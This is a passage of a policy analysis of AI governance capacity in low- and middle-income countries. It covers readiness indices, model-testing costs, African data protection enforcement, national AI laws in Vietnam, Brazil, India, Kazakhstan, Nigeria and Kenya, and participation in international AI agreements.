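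UNESCO carries out readiness assessments of individual countries with their governments, to help them apply its Recommendation on AI ethics. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, say the assessments emphasise legal, economic and technological infrastructure. An assessment can record that a regulator has no staff, which a composite score would hide. But the assessments provide no simple way to compare countries, and they rely on the cooperation of the government being assessed.

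Another index, AGILE, is the source for the implementation gap mentioned earlier. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), such an index is valuable for the gaps it reveals, such as strong strategy documents alongside weak enforcement. However, AGILE's sample is small and leaves out most of the countries where capacity is likely to be lowest.

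### Who can test an AI system

None of these scores measures whether a country has people who can examine a model. Partnership on AI studied this by interviewing 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Interviews reveal obstacles, though not how common they are.

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Stanford University's HELM project, which evaluated 30 language models in 42 scenarios, spent about $38,000 on access to closed models and used some 19,500 hours of processor time on the open ones, or more than two years on a single processor. A regulator checking one product would need far less, but renting suitable processors from Google's cloud service costs about $500 to $64,000 a month. Partnership on AI puts initial allocations for trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The AI safety institutes of the United States and the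 United Kingdom received $82 million and $65 million in 2025. These budgets may not cover the same work, so comparisons between them are rough.

Expertise is also scarce. One interviewee said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, partly because few people yet understand the relevant standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI within an organisation. Trained people often emigrate for better pay. Demand for such tests is weak too. Another interviewee reported that it comes mainly from companies with foreign clients, who must satisfy rules such as the EU's.

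Some tests developed abroad must be adapted before they can be used locally. A widely used test for bias in language models covers race, religion, disability and several other characteristics but leaves out caste. Before evaluators in India could begin, they had to review its question templates by hand, have people check them for local relevance, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures. Data protection law can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, trains models on data stored on separate local devices because local law and rules on keeping data in the country ruled out cheaper approaches.

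How much the assurance gap matters depends on the harm. A model's ability to help design a weapon is much the same in Nairobi as in London, so Kenya could rely on a British test. Bias against a local caste or ethnic group needs a local test. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests carry over only partly, because a model that refuses in English might comply in an untested language. The gap is a serious problem for residents of poorer countries, but a smaller one for global safety than one would expect from the difference in budgets, provided that someone capable does the testing and shares the results.

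### Four types of country

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sort countries in the Global South by capability and by what their governments want from AI. They reject rankings, which imply that all countries are at different points on the same path. They divide capability into five dimensions: technical infrastructure, innovation and research, capital and industry, talent, and institutions and regulation. To classify a country, they look at hard data on at least two or three of these, then at its policies, budgets and partnerships, and check the results against each other.

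| Type | Capability | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Growth and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexibility through regional, mostly voluntary rules | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Rules and technology of their own | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

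The typology is useful for deciding what kind of help to offer. A Pacific island state that adopts a UNESCO template may need a shared regional regulator more than legal advice, while India would probably want a say in the rules. Cai and Guan attribute the position of the external-embedding countries to structural limits rather than "a lack of volition". If they are right, this group fits premise 3 best.

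The capability scale mixes the ability to build AI with the ability to govern it. Investment and computing power help place the United Arab Emirates in a higher tier than Singapore, although neither provides a government with inspectors. Cai and Guan say that publishing a strategy is not in itself governance capability, but they also list national strategies among their measures of institutional capacity. They describe the Oxford Insights index as having three pillars, but its 2025 edition has six, which suggests that some of their account of the evidence is out of date.

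### Data protection as a track record

Data protection laws offer evidence of what governments do after passing a law. As in AI regulation, officials handle complaints, investigate companies' computer systems and deal with multinationals that have no local office. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Data protection training program and toolkit* reports that some African authorities already apply these laws to AI.

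As of April 2026, 44 of Africa's 54 countries had a data protection law and 37 had an operational authority, according to CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya. The dashboard's summary also lists seven countries with no general law and a further 17 without a fully operational authority, but these figures do not match its totals. The totals imply ten countries without a law and, if every authority has a law behind it, seven with a law but no working regulator. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports slightly higher counts, 45 laws and 39 authorities, which come from a company that sells payment technology.

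A data protection authority may be operational and still be able to do very little. Comparable figures for budgets and staff are hard to find, but complaints about shortages are consistent. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa* that Nigeria's government has been sued for failing to fund its authority, that the authority in Mauritius has protested against a budget cut, and that a Kenyan report found the country's authority had too little money and too few staff. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* describes South Africa's regulator as one of the best resourced on the continent, yet it has reported funding shortfalls and trouble keeping skilled staff. Oxford Insights gives Kenya 70.6 for governance, above Iceland's 65.3, so a country can score well even when its regulator is short of money and staff.

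The lawsuit in Nigeria and the budget cut in Mauritius are hard to reconcile with premise 3. A government that cuts a regulator's funding has made a choice, even if money is tight.

According to Tech Hive Advisory's *The Year of the Teeth* (2025), African regulators moved from adopting laws to enforcing them in 2025. In July of that year, Uganda obtained its first criminal conviction under its data law, and the director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent. Nigeria's data protection commission fined MultiChoice, a television company, $500,000 for privacy violations. Nigeria also fined Meta $220 million, which Raji's *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (2026) cites as a sign that enforcement has begun.

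Any total for fines across Africa would be a guess. Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report* relays a digital-rights group's complaint that African authorities, unlike those in Europe, keep their investigations and decisions largely secret. This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the known cases are part of steady enforcement or nearly the only ones.

Cross-border cooperation is at an earlier stage. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* reports that the continent's network of data protection authorities has adopted a roadmap for 2026 to 2030 and admitted Malawi, Guinea, Togo and Madagascar. But much of the evidence an African regulator might want is on American servers. Partnership on AI points out that a United States privacy law forbids companies to give private communications to foreign authorities unless their country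 has a suitable treaty or agreement with the United States. Without one, even a well-staffed and well-funded regulator could be unable to obtain the messages it needs.

The record suggests that many African states have acquired legal authority and a regulator, but that money, specialists and foreign cooperation lag behind. It also shows that capacity can grow within a few years, as premise 4 requires, but not how much of the growth came from outside help.

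### Lesotho, Nigeria and the United States

Lesotho passed a Data Protection Act in 2011, but more than a decade later, according to Cenfri, the government had still not appointed the commission that was supposed to enforce it. A country with a strict AI law and no staffed regulator would be in much the same position. A simple count of laws would include Lesotho's, but a law without a regulator gives a country only legal authority, one of the six parts in the table above. An unenforced law may still have some effect, because companies with a reputation to protect might follow it, but it would not deter fraudsters.

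Nigeria shows the reverse. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists it among the countries whose AI bills were still before the legislature, yet it had already penalised one of the world's largest technology companies. When an AI system misuses personal data, Nigeria has more governance capacity than a country with a strong AI statute but no staff to enforce it. Okolo and Raji also cite critics who doubt that poorer countries can enforce rules modelled on the EU's. Adding duties to a working regulator may be a better use of scarce staff.

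However, Nigeria's capacity doesn't extend to every harm. A data regulator can fine a broadcaster, but it has little power over someone who runs a downloaded model on their own laptop. Such cases fall to police and prosecutors, and the AI indices barely measure their ability to investigate computer crime. A single score for a country's governance capacity is therefore misleading for anyone concerned with a particular risk.

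The United States has the means to regulate AI on a large scale, including courts, specialists, a well-funded testing institute and jurisdiction over many of the most important AI companies. In 2025, California imposed transparency requirements on frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million. Federal policy went the other way. Iida and colleagues quote an assessment that it now focuses "less on ethical safeguards and more on maintaining a competitive edge". The country's Global Index score of 53.3, barely above Kyrgyzstan's, reflects American governments' choices far more than their capacity. Anyone who wants stricter federal rules has to persuade Congress, the White House or the voters.

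## National and regional AI rules, region by region

Older counts of AI rules in LMICs mostly counted strategies. *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, found 26 LMICs with an AI policy or strategy, about 19% of all LMICs. Under the World Bank's classification at the time, these were about 28% of upper-middle-income countries (15 of 54), 17% of lower-middle-income countries (nine of 54) and 7% of low-income countries (two of 28). The essay used data on 69 countries from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It in effect counted every LMIC outside the data as having no policy, so the true shares were probably higher. Lack of capacity could explain why the share was lower in poorer groups, but poorer countries may also have less AI to regulate.

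The Igarapé Institute used a database of 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024. The 734 figure can't be compared with the essay's 26, because one country can account for dozens of initiatives and some come from companies. Most of the initiatives were in high-income countries, and few anywhere were legally binding. The institute warns that countries differ in how much they disclose, so part of the gap between rich and poor countries may reflect what they publish.

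Okolo and Raji list 13 African countries that had strategies or draft policies as of July 2025: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia and Zambia. Ten of these are in sub-Saharan Africa, where Oxford Insights counts 29 countries with a strategy or one in preparation. Some of the difference may be real growth in the number of strategies, but "in preparation" can describe a government that has done little more than announce a plan.

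Since the essay appeared, a few LMICs have passed binding laws. Kazakhstan's AI law came into force in January 2026, and Vietnam's followed on 1 March. *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) describes Vietnam's as the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia. Brazil had been expected to legislate earlier, but in July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off its vote until after the October elections.

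| Region | Countries with a strategy | Binding AI laws in force | Pending bills and drafts | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13, including drafts | None identified | Nigeria (four, merged), Kenya (one) | July 2025, Okolo and Raji |
| South and Southeast Asia | At least 6 | 1 (Vietnam) | Thailand (two), India (one, on digital technology generally) | Strategies and drafts: 2024–25, Okolo and Raji; law: March 2026, Le |
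| Central Asia | At least 3 (Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan) | 1 (Kazakhstan) | No reliable count | National strategies, 2022–24; Kazakhstan's law, January 2026 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | At least 6 | At least 1 (Peru) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico (one each) | Strategies and bills: 2024–25, Okolo and Raji; Brazil: July 2026, Startupi |
| Pacific islands | 0, with two frameworks in preparation | 0 | None identified | Mid-2025, Okolo and Raji |

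The figures for Asia and Latin America are minimums, because Okolo and Raji give examples rather than full lists. Two of the six Latin American countries with strategies, Chile and Uruguay, are high-income. Okolo and Raji list Peru's "Law 3814" as a pending bill, but the correct number is 31814, and Peru's Congress passed it in July 2023. The law mainly promotes the use of AI.

Kazakhstan, Peru and Vietnam are all upper-middle-income countries, although Vietnam joined that group only in July 2026. The table contains no low-income country with a binding AI law.

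### What the regional documents require

Regional bodies have written guidance that also reaches countries with no AI policy of their own. The African Union, which has 55 members, released a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could become the foundation for a binding instrument. The strategy divides risks into four groups:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies;
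- system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection;
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, which include misinformation and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

In April 2025, 49 members of the African Union endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI, which proposed a $60 billion fund. The fund would build infrastructure and reduce the risk of investing in young companies, so it would do more to help countries use AI than to help them govern it.

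The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics for companies and governments in February 2024. The guide matches human oversight to the severity and probability of harm. Minimal-risk systems can run with little supervision, medium-risk systems need people to step in when necessary, and high-risk systems need human control at all times. The guide is the most practical of the regional documents because it includes case studies and a risk assessment template. A small regulator could ask companies to complete the template, but the guide does not give regulators the power to require it.

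Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed to the Santiago Declaration at a summit in October 2023. It adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and, like that text, is not binding. It calls for reducing risks but doesn't sort them into categories. At the summit, the governments also set up a working group, led by Chile, to propose an intergovernmental AI council for the region.

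The Pacific documents are mostly about digital technology in general. In the Lagatoi Declaration of 2023, Pacific countries and territories committed to faster digital transformation, and an action plan for 2024 to 2030 sets out the priorities. Fiji plans a National AI Framework by 2027. Papua New Guinea said in April 2025 that it was finalising a framework for adopting AI. Okolo and Raji found that none of the 14 Pacific states they looked at had a standalone AI governance framework yet, and recommended that these states cooperate because they are so small.

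None of these documents would close a leak by itself, because none can compel a government to act. They also mostly address harm to the region's own people rather than to people elsewhere.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's AI law is the best test of what a middle-income country can write into law. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025, after the government drafted it in only three months, according to Le. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that represents companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the timetable was too short for rigorous analysis. Mondaq's *A Closer Look At Vietnam's New AI Law* explains that the law replaced most of the AI provisions in Vietnam's law on the digital technology industry, which was passed earlier the same year.

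Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into three tiers, according to *Vietnam* (Massmann, 2026), a law firm's summary for its clients. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm life, health, rights or national security. Their providers must manage risks continuously, ensure human oversight and register the systems, and some systems must pass an assessment before they go on the market. Medium-risk systems are those that might confuse or manipulate users. Their providers must be open with users and accept sample audits. Low-risk systems face little oversight.

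Only systems on a list issued by the prime minister count as high-risk, according to Mondaq. This lets the government respond quickly when technology changes, but the strictest duties could apply to few systems. The tiers depend on the harm or confusion a system might cause, and general capability alone does not place a model in the top tier. A highly capable general-purpose system could still qualify if the prime minister thought it dangerous enough to list.

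Vietnam's AI law addresses catastrophic harm through its definition of a "serious incident". Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, an English text of the opening articles, defines this as an event that causes or is likely to cause significant damage to life, health, property, cybersecurity or several other interests. The definition is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, but it applies to events that occur while a system is operating, so it is a weak safeguard against harm that has to be prevented in advance. The law also exempts AI activities that exclusively serve national defence, security or cryptography.

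The law's definitions cover more misuse of downloaded models than one might expect. A "developer" includes an individual who fine-tunes a model, or trains it further. Someone in Hanoi who retrained an open-weight model to remove its refusals would probably count as one, and might also break the law's ban on circumventing safety controls. A person who only ran the model for private, non-commercial purposes would not have the duties of a "deployer", but the ban on using AI for unlawful purposes would still apply. The definitions do not help much with the harder problem of finding such people.

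On paper, officials have considerable powers. According to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, the Ministry of Science and Technology leads nationally, and provincial governments are responsible for their own areas. During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, logs, training data and other necessary information. Massmann reports that foreign providers of high-risk systems that need an assessment before sale must open an office in Vietnam or appoint a representative there, while foreign providers of other high-risk systems must keep a local contact point. This gives the ministry someone to question and fine, which regulators in many LMICs lack when a company is based abroad.

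Under Article 29, an unusually strict provision of Vietnam's law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate victims even if it followed every rule, unless the victim caused the damage intentionally or the cause was an emergency or similar event. This differs from the account of Rohit Kumar, who runs an AI compliance company and told Le that Vietnam's liability rules are based on fault. The deployer can then recover the money from the developer only if the two have agreed to this. A Vietnamese hospital that used a foreign diagnostic system might therefore bear the whole cost of a failure it could not have detected.

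Vietnam's AI law leaves administrative penalties to a government decree. In November 2026, the government issued Decree 401 on the digital technology industry. VietnamPlus' *Fines of up to 200 million VND for violations in digital technology* reports a maximum fine of 200 million dong (about $7,830) for organisations and half that for individuals. It says the decree takes effect on 22 November, whereas Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) gives 22 December. The maximum fine would not deter a frontier developer, but the decree covers the wider industry, so the government may yet set higher fines for breaches of the AI law itself.

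Vietnam has set larger penalties for breaking its rules on sending personal data abroad. Mondaq's *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity And Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* describes an August 2026 decree that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's previous year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, more than 6,000 times the maximum under Decree 401. A shortage of inspectors doesn't explain this difference, because writing a larger fine into a decree doesn't require more inspectors.

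It is too early to judge how the AI law works in practice. Companies whose systems were already in use when it took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The authorities could also use their powers mainly for other purposes. The law bans forged material that threatens national security or public order, and two lawyers whom Le quotes believe the bans are deliberately broad so that officials can interpret them flexibly. Strong enforcement against political deepfakes would be weak evidence that the ministry could stop a dangerous model.

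### Kazakhstan and India

Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law in November 2025, two months after the country created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development to lead on AI policy and oversight. The law classifies systems by risk, requires labels on synthetic content and bans practices such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The country's general code of administrative offences sets the penalties. Like Vietnam, Kazakhstan focuses on how people use AI systems, and its law has no separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

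India has taken the opposite course. In November 2025, its information technology ministry published AI governance guidelines, which concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. The guidelines rely on existing statutes, voluntary commitments and sector regulators. They propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in testing and research. They carry no penalties of their own, but other laws do, such as the data protection act, under which fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees.

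India's guidelines are more explicit about severe risks than many binding laws. They name loss of control over AI systems as a risk to manage, but they don't require developers to address it. A count of binding AI laws would put India behind Kazakhstan, even though India has far more AI researchers and companies and probably more people who could evaluate a model. An older proposal, the Digital India Act, would replace India's main technology statute from 2000, but it would cover much more than AI.

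### Brazil

Brazil has working regulators but has not passed an AI law. The Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies took it up early the next year. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the Chamber's version, had expected to deliver it by the end of 2025, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. In late May 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, promised a text by 9 June. TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* quotes him as saying that some people wanted to leave it until 2027 but that parliament could not delay further.

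The text was still unfinished on 9 June. Brasil 247's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* explains that any change in the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so Motta wanted the two houses to agree first. The Chamber did not vote before the elections, and no vote had been reported by early December.

The Senate's version of Brazil's AI bill names the national data protection authority as the main regulator. It bans uses classed as excessively risky. Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* lists autonomous weapons, systems for producing child sexual abuse material, and the assessment of personality traits to predict crimes. Self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and recruitment count as high-risk. Companies could face fines of up to 50 million reais per violation, capped at 2% of revenue in Brazil.

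The bill also comes closer than Vietnam's tiers to regulating frontier models. The Senate's text puts extra duties, including testing and documentation, on developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose "systemic risk". It defines that risk mainly by effects on fundamental rights, so it is only partly aimed at catastrophic accidents or misuse.

The Chamber may weaken or remove some of this. Ribeiro told reporters that he would take the risk classification out of the bill and leave it to regulators, because a technology can be high-risk at first and become less so after testing. His argument is reasonable, but the change would make the law depend heavily on the regulators' skill and independence. An understaffed regulator might put off classifying anything.

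While its AI bill is stuck in the Chamber, Brazil still regulates some uses of AI. According to Startupi, companies must adapt to immediate and severe requirements from the electoral court for the 2026 elections. On 3 December, the Chamber also approved a digital markets bill. It would let Cade, the competition authority, impose special obligations on the largest digital companies, according to O Liberal's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais*. The Senate must still approve that bill, but the vote shows that the Chamber can pass complicated legislation on powerful technology firms, so the AI bill's delay probably has more to do with disagreement than with an inability to legislate.

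### Nigeria and Kenya

On 3 December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four AI bills merged into one. Okolo and Raji look most closely at one of the four, the Control of Usage of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Nigeria Bill. It lists principles such as transparency, fairness and respect for privacy, makes users and developers accountable for the consequences of their systems, and provides for risk assessments and penalties. But it has no risk levels, and Okolo and Raji conclude that it lacks the legal and technical detail needed to govern how people build and deploy AI. For example, an inspector would have little basis for penalising a company over a careless risk assessment.

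Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 would create a society to promote ethical AI and robotics and would require licences for these technologies. Critics say the bill is too narrow and has no effective means of enforcement. If licensing applied to ordinary software, a small office could also have to process thousands of applications while the riskiest users never applied.

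Both bills mention safety in general terms, but neither sets out duties for highly capable general-purpose models. This may matter less than it seems, because both countries could rely on foreign tests for dangerous capabilities. Being able to trace criminals who use AI and share evidence with foreign police would probably help Nigeria more in dealing with cross-border harm.

### Borrowing from the EU AI Act

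The EU's AI Act is the most common model for these laws. Vietnam draws on it, and Okolo and Raji describe the bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico as similarly risk-based. Chile's bill is especially close, with four levels of risk, from unacceptable to none.

Governments have good reasons to borrow foreign AI rules. A ministry with only a few lawyers can start from a detailed text that others have already debated, and a law that resembles Europe's is easier for companies that sell in both markets. Reputation may also play a part. The LessWrong essay cites the theory of policy diffusion, which holds that governments tend to copy more developed and influential countries. It also warns that adopting foreign rules with little regard for local conditions could do more harm than good. Many governments had already set a precedent by modeling their privacy laws on the EU's.

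Few governments copy the EU's AI law in full. A Vietnamese official said that the country's law was safer than South Korea's and promoted development as strongly as Japan's, which suggests that the drafters had compared several models. Ribeiro held public hearings and travelled to study foreign laws before writing his version of the Brazilian bill. The African Union's risk categories have no close equivalent in the EU's law.

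Borrowing another jurisdiction's AI rules goes wrong when a government copies the duties without the institutions that make companies fulfil them. The EU, for example, relies on national market authorities, technical standards, independent bodies that assess certain products, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

Mexico's 2024 bill would require regulatory approval before anyone deploys an AI system. If companies submitted 1,000 systems a year and each took one examiner ten working days to review, the regulator would need around 45 examiners for this task alone, assuming each works about 220 days a year. With ten examiners, it would have a backlog of nearly 800 systems after the first year. It would then have to approve systems without reviewing them or delay products that may be harmless.

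Market size also affects whether foreign companies comply. The bills in Chile and Mexico would apply to some companies abroad, as the EU's Act does. A developer that ignores the EU's rules risks losing access to about 450 million people, but one that ignored a small island state's rules would lose very little, and it might withdraw its service if they were expensive to follow. Vietnam's requirement for a local representative makes fines easier to collect, but it works only if the company thinks the market is worth the trouble.

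Many of the copies also leave out the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the part that matters most for catastrophic risk. These rules are separate from the EU's well-known risk levels, which sort systems largely by use, such as recruitment or policing. They set stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A government can copy the risk levels and still have no rule that addresses a model's dangerous capabilities. If the EU enforces its rules well, other countries gain some protection anyway, because the same models are sold there.

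Borrowing foreign rules works better when an existing authority can take on the new duties. Brazil's digital markets bill follows laws in the EU and the United Kingdom, but it gives the job to Cade and creates a new unit there. The bill applies only to companies that have revenue above 5 billion reais in Brazil or 50 billion worldwide and meet six further criteria, so Cade would deal with only a few very large firms. Similarly, an AI law that began with a short list of dangerous uses would be easier for a small regulator to enforce than one that covered every system on the market.

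### Capacity or choice

According to Premise 3, governance in these countries is weak largely because they lack capacity. If that were true everywhere, we would expect small and poor states to have no rules, and other governments to pass demanding laws and then fail to staff them. If choice were the main cause, we would expect more shelved bills, more low fines and more governments openly choosing not to regulate. Both patterns exist, but mostly in different countries.

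Premise 3 fits the Pacific islands well. A state with a population of a few tens of thousands can't easily maintain a specialist AI regulator, even if it wants one. The premise probably fits most low-income countries too. Rwanda, for example, has a strategy but not the money to carry it out, as the first section showed.

A shortage of trained officials does not explain the gaps in AI governance well in the larger middle-income countries. India decided that it didn't need an AI law. Brazil has regulators and a detailed bill, but politicians have held up the vote. Vietnam wrote strong inspection powers into its AI law but has so far set much smaller fines for the technology industry than for data protection breaches. More training for officials would not have changed any of these outcomes.

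The evidence from Nigeria and Kenya is less clear. Okolo and Raji's criticisms of the two countries' bills suggest a shortage of drafting expertise, which outsiders could help to supply. But a bill's slow progress is weak evidence about capacity, because passing a law takes few resources compared with enforcing it.

Capacity and choice can also be hard to separate. A government without inspectors may sensibly decline to pass a strict law, since honest companies would bear the cost while others ignored it. Help with inspectors could then change its decision. This is the best defence of premise 3 for countries that have not legislated, but it is much less convincing for India, which has the specialists to enforce at least a narrow law.

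For LMICs as a whole, the premise therefore deserves less confidence than the 80% used in the earlier calculation. That figure could be reasonable for the Pacific islands and most low-income countries, but they have the least AI activity, so helping them would do little to reduce global risk, except for harms that follow the weakest-link rule.

Vietnam should soon provide better evidence. Its law requires the authorities to publish their inspection findings and penalty decisions. Most companies with older systems must comply by March 2027. If officials then inspect important systems and issue well-reasoned decisions, that will suggest a middle-income country can build AI enforcement within a few years. If they publish almost nothing, the ministry's budget and vacancies would help show whether it lacked the resources to enforce the law or was unwilling to do so.

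## Which countries have a seat in international AI governance

Most LMICs have had little part in international agreements on AI so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compared seven international initiatives outside the United Nations. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had taken part in none of them and 44 in only one or two. Seven had taken part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

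| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

### How the choice of initiatives shapes the figure

The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies. One of the initiatives was a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. Two other countries took part in six initiatives, which must be all except the G7 statement. If that statement were left out of the sample, nine countries would have taken part in every initiative.

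The other six initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the similar principles of the G20 group of large economies, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The advisory body left out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* describes as still the only text that all 194 states adopted. Including it would have reduced the 118 to roughly zero. The advisory body also excluded two General Assembly resolutions on AI and all purely regional initiatives. It did not count countries as represented through the African Union, which has its own seat in the G20. Doing so would have reduced the 118 to 70, because 48 of them are African.

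There is a good case for the narrower sample, because a government gives up very little by supporting a General Assembly resolution, whereas in the seven initiatives the governments that host frontier developers discuss AI with one another. But the figure does not separate countries that were kept out from countries that did not apply. A country cannot simply join the G7, but a country outside the OECD can adhere to the OECD's principles, as Egypt has done.

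The figure is also a poor measure of how countries govern AI at home. Vietnam now has one of the few binding AI laws in any LMIC, though it took part in none of the seven initiatives, while the United States took part in all seven and has no comparable federal law.

Since 2024, the UN has created two bodies of its own, the AI summits have attracted many more signatories, and China has founded an organisation whose members are mostly LMICs. At least 13 African countries have signed its founding agreement. Only six African countries had taken part in any of the seven initiatives, so at least seven of the 13 come from the group of 118.

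### Presence, voice and obligation

Having a seat can mean several things. A country has presence if it can attend the meetings or sign the text, voice if it can influence the wording, and an obligation if it must do something it could otherwise refuse. The United States, for example, had presence and voice in the Council of Europe treaty because it helped draft the text and signed it on the first day. But it has not ratified the treaty, so it has almost no obligation.

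The table counts presence only. It uses the World Bank's July 2026 income groups and leaves out the EU, which also belongs to the first four.

| Body or text | Countries | LMICs among them | Low-income countries | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (May 2024) | 46 | 8 | None | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention (October 2026) | 20 | 8 | None | Binding on parties once in force |
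| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 | 10 | Rwanda | Voluntary |
| Network of AI safety institutes (founding members, November 2024) | 9 | 1 | None | Voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (August 2026) | 37 | More than 30 | At least 2 | Founding treaty, with ratification under way |

### The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention

Under the OECD's AI principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. A revision in May 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The eight LMICs that adhered at that point were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, Mexico, Peru, Türkiye and Ukraine. All except Egypt are upper-middle-income. Adherents promise to promote the principles, but the OECD cannot penalise a government that ignores them.

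The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any country that commits to its provisions can join, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories as of October 2026.

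As of July 2025, none of the treaty's signatories belonged to the Global Majority. Uruguay became the first when it signed that September, but it is a high-income country. The eight LMICs that have signed are Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine, all upper-middle-income members of the Council of Europe. No lower-middle-income or low-income country has signed, so the treaty does not yet include the countries that probably have the least governance capacity.

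The treaty is not in force either. It takes effect three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only party to have done so in October. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs all three member ratifications.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, discusses why governments have been slow to ratify. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules, whereas signing brings some of the reputational benefit immediately. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Under the law of treaties, however,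 a state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies.

If the treaty takes effect, its parties will meet in a conference that interprets the text and monitors how they carry it out. Portfolio points out that the conference will not be a court and will not have the power to impose sanctions. Each party can either apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU declared that it would rely on its own AI Act. The treaty would therefore add little to what the EU already requires, and Ukraine would have considerable freedom to decide what its companies must do.

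### The summits and the safety institutes

Ten LMICs signed the declaration from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China attended but did not sign.

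Later summits attracted more signatories but paid less attention to severe risk. China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to join. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, making it the most widely endorsed of the four summit declarations. India was also the first LMIC to host a summit. But safe and trusted AI was only one of the summit's seven themes, which also included skills, energy use and access to computing power. The declaration is voluntary and does not commit governments to test or restrict any model.

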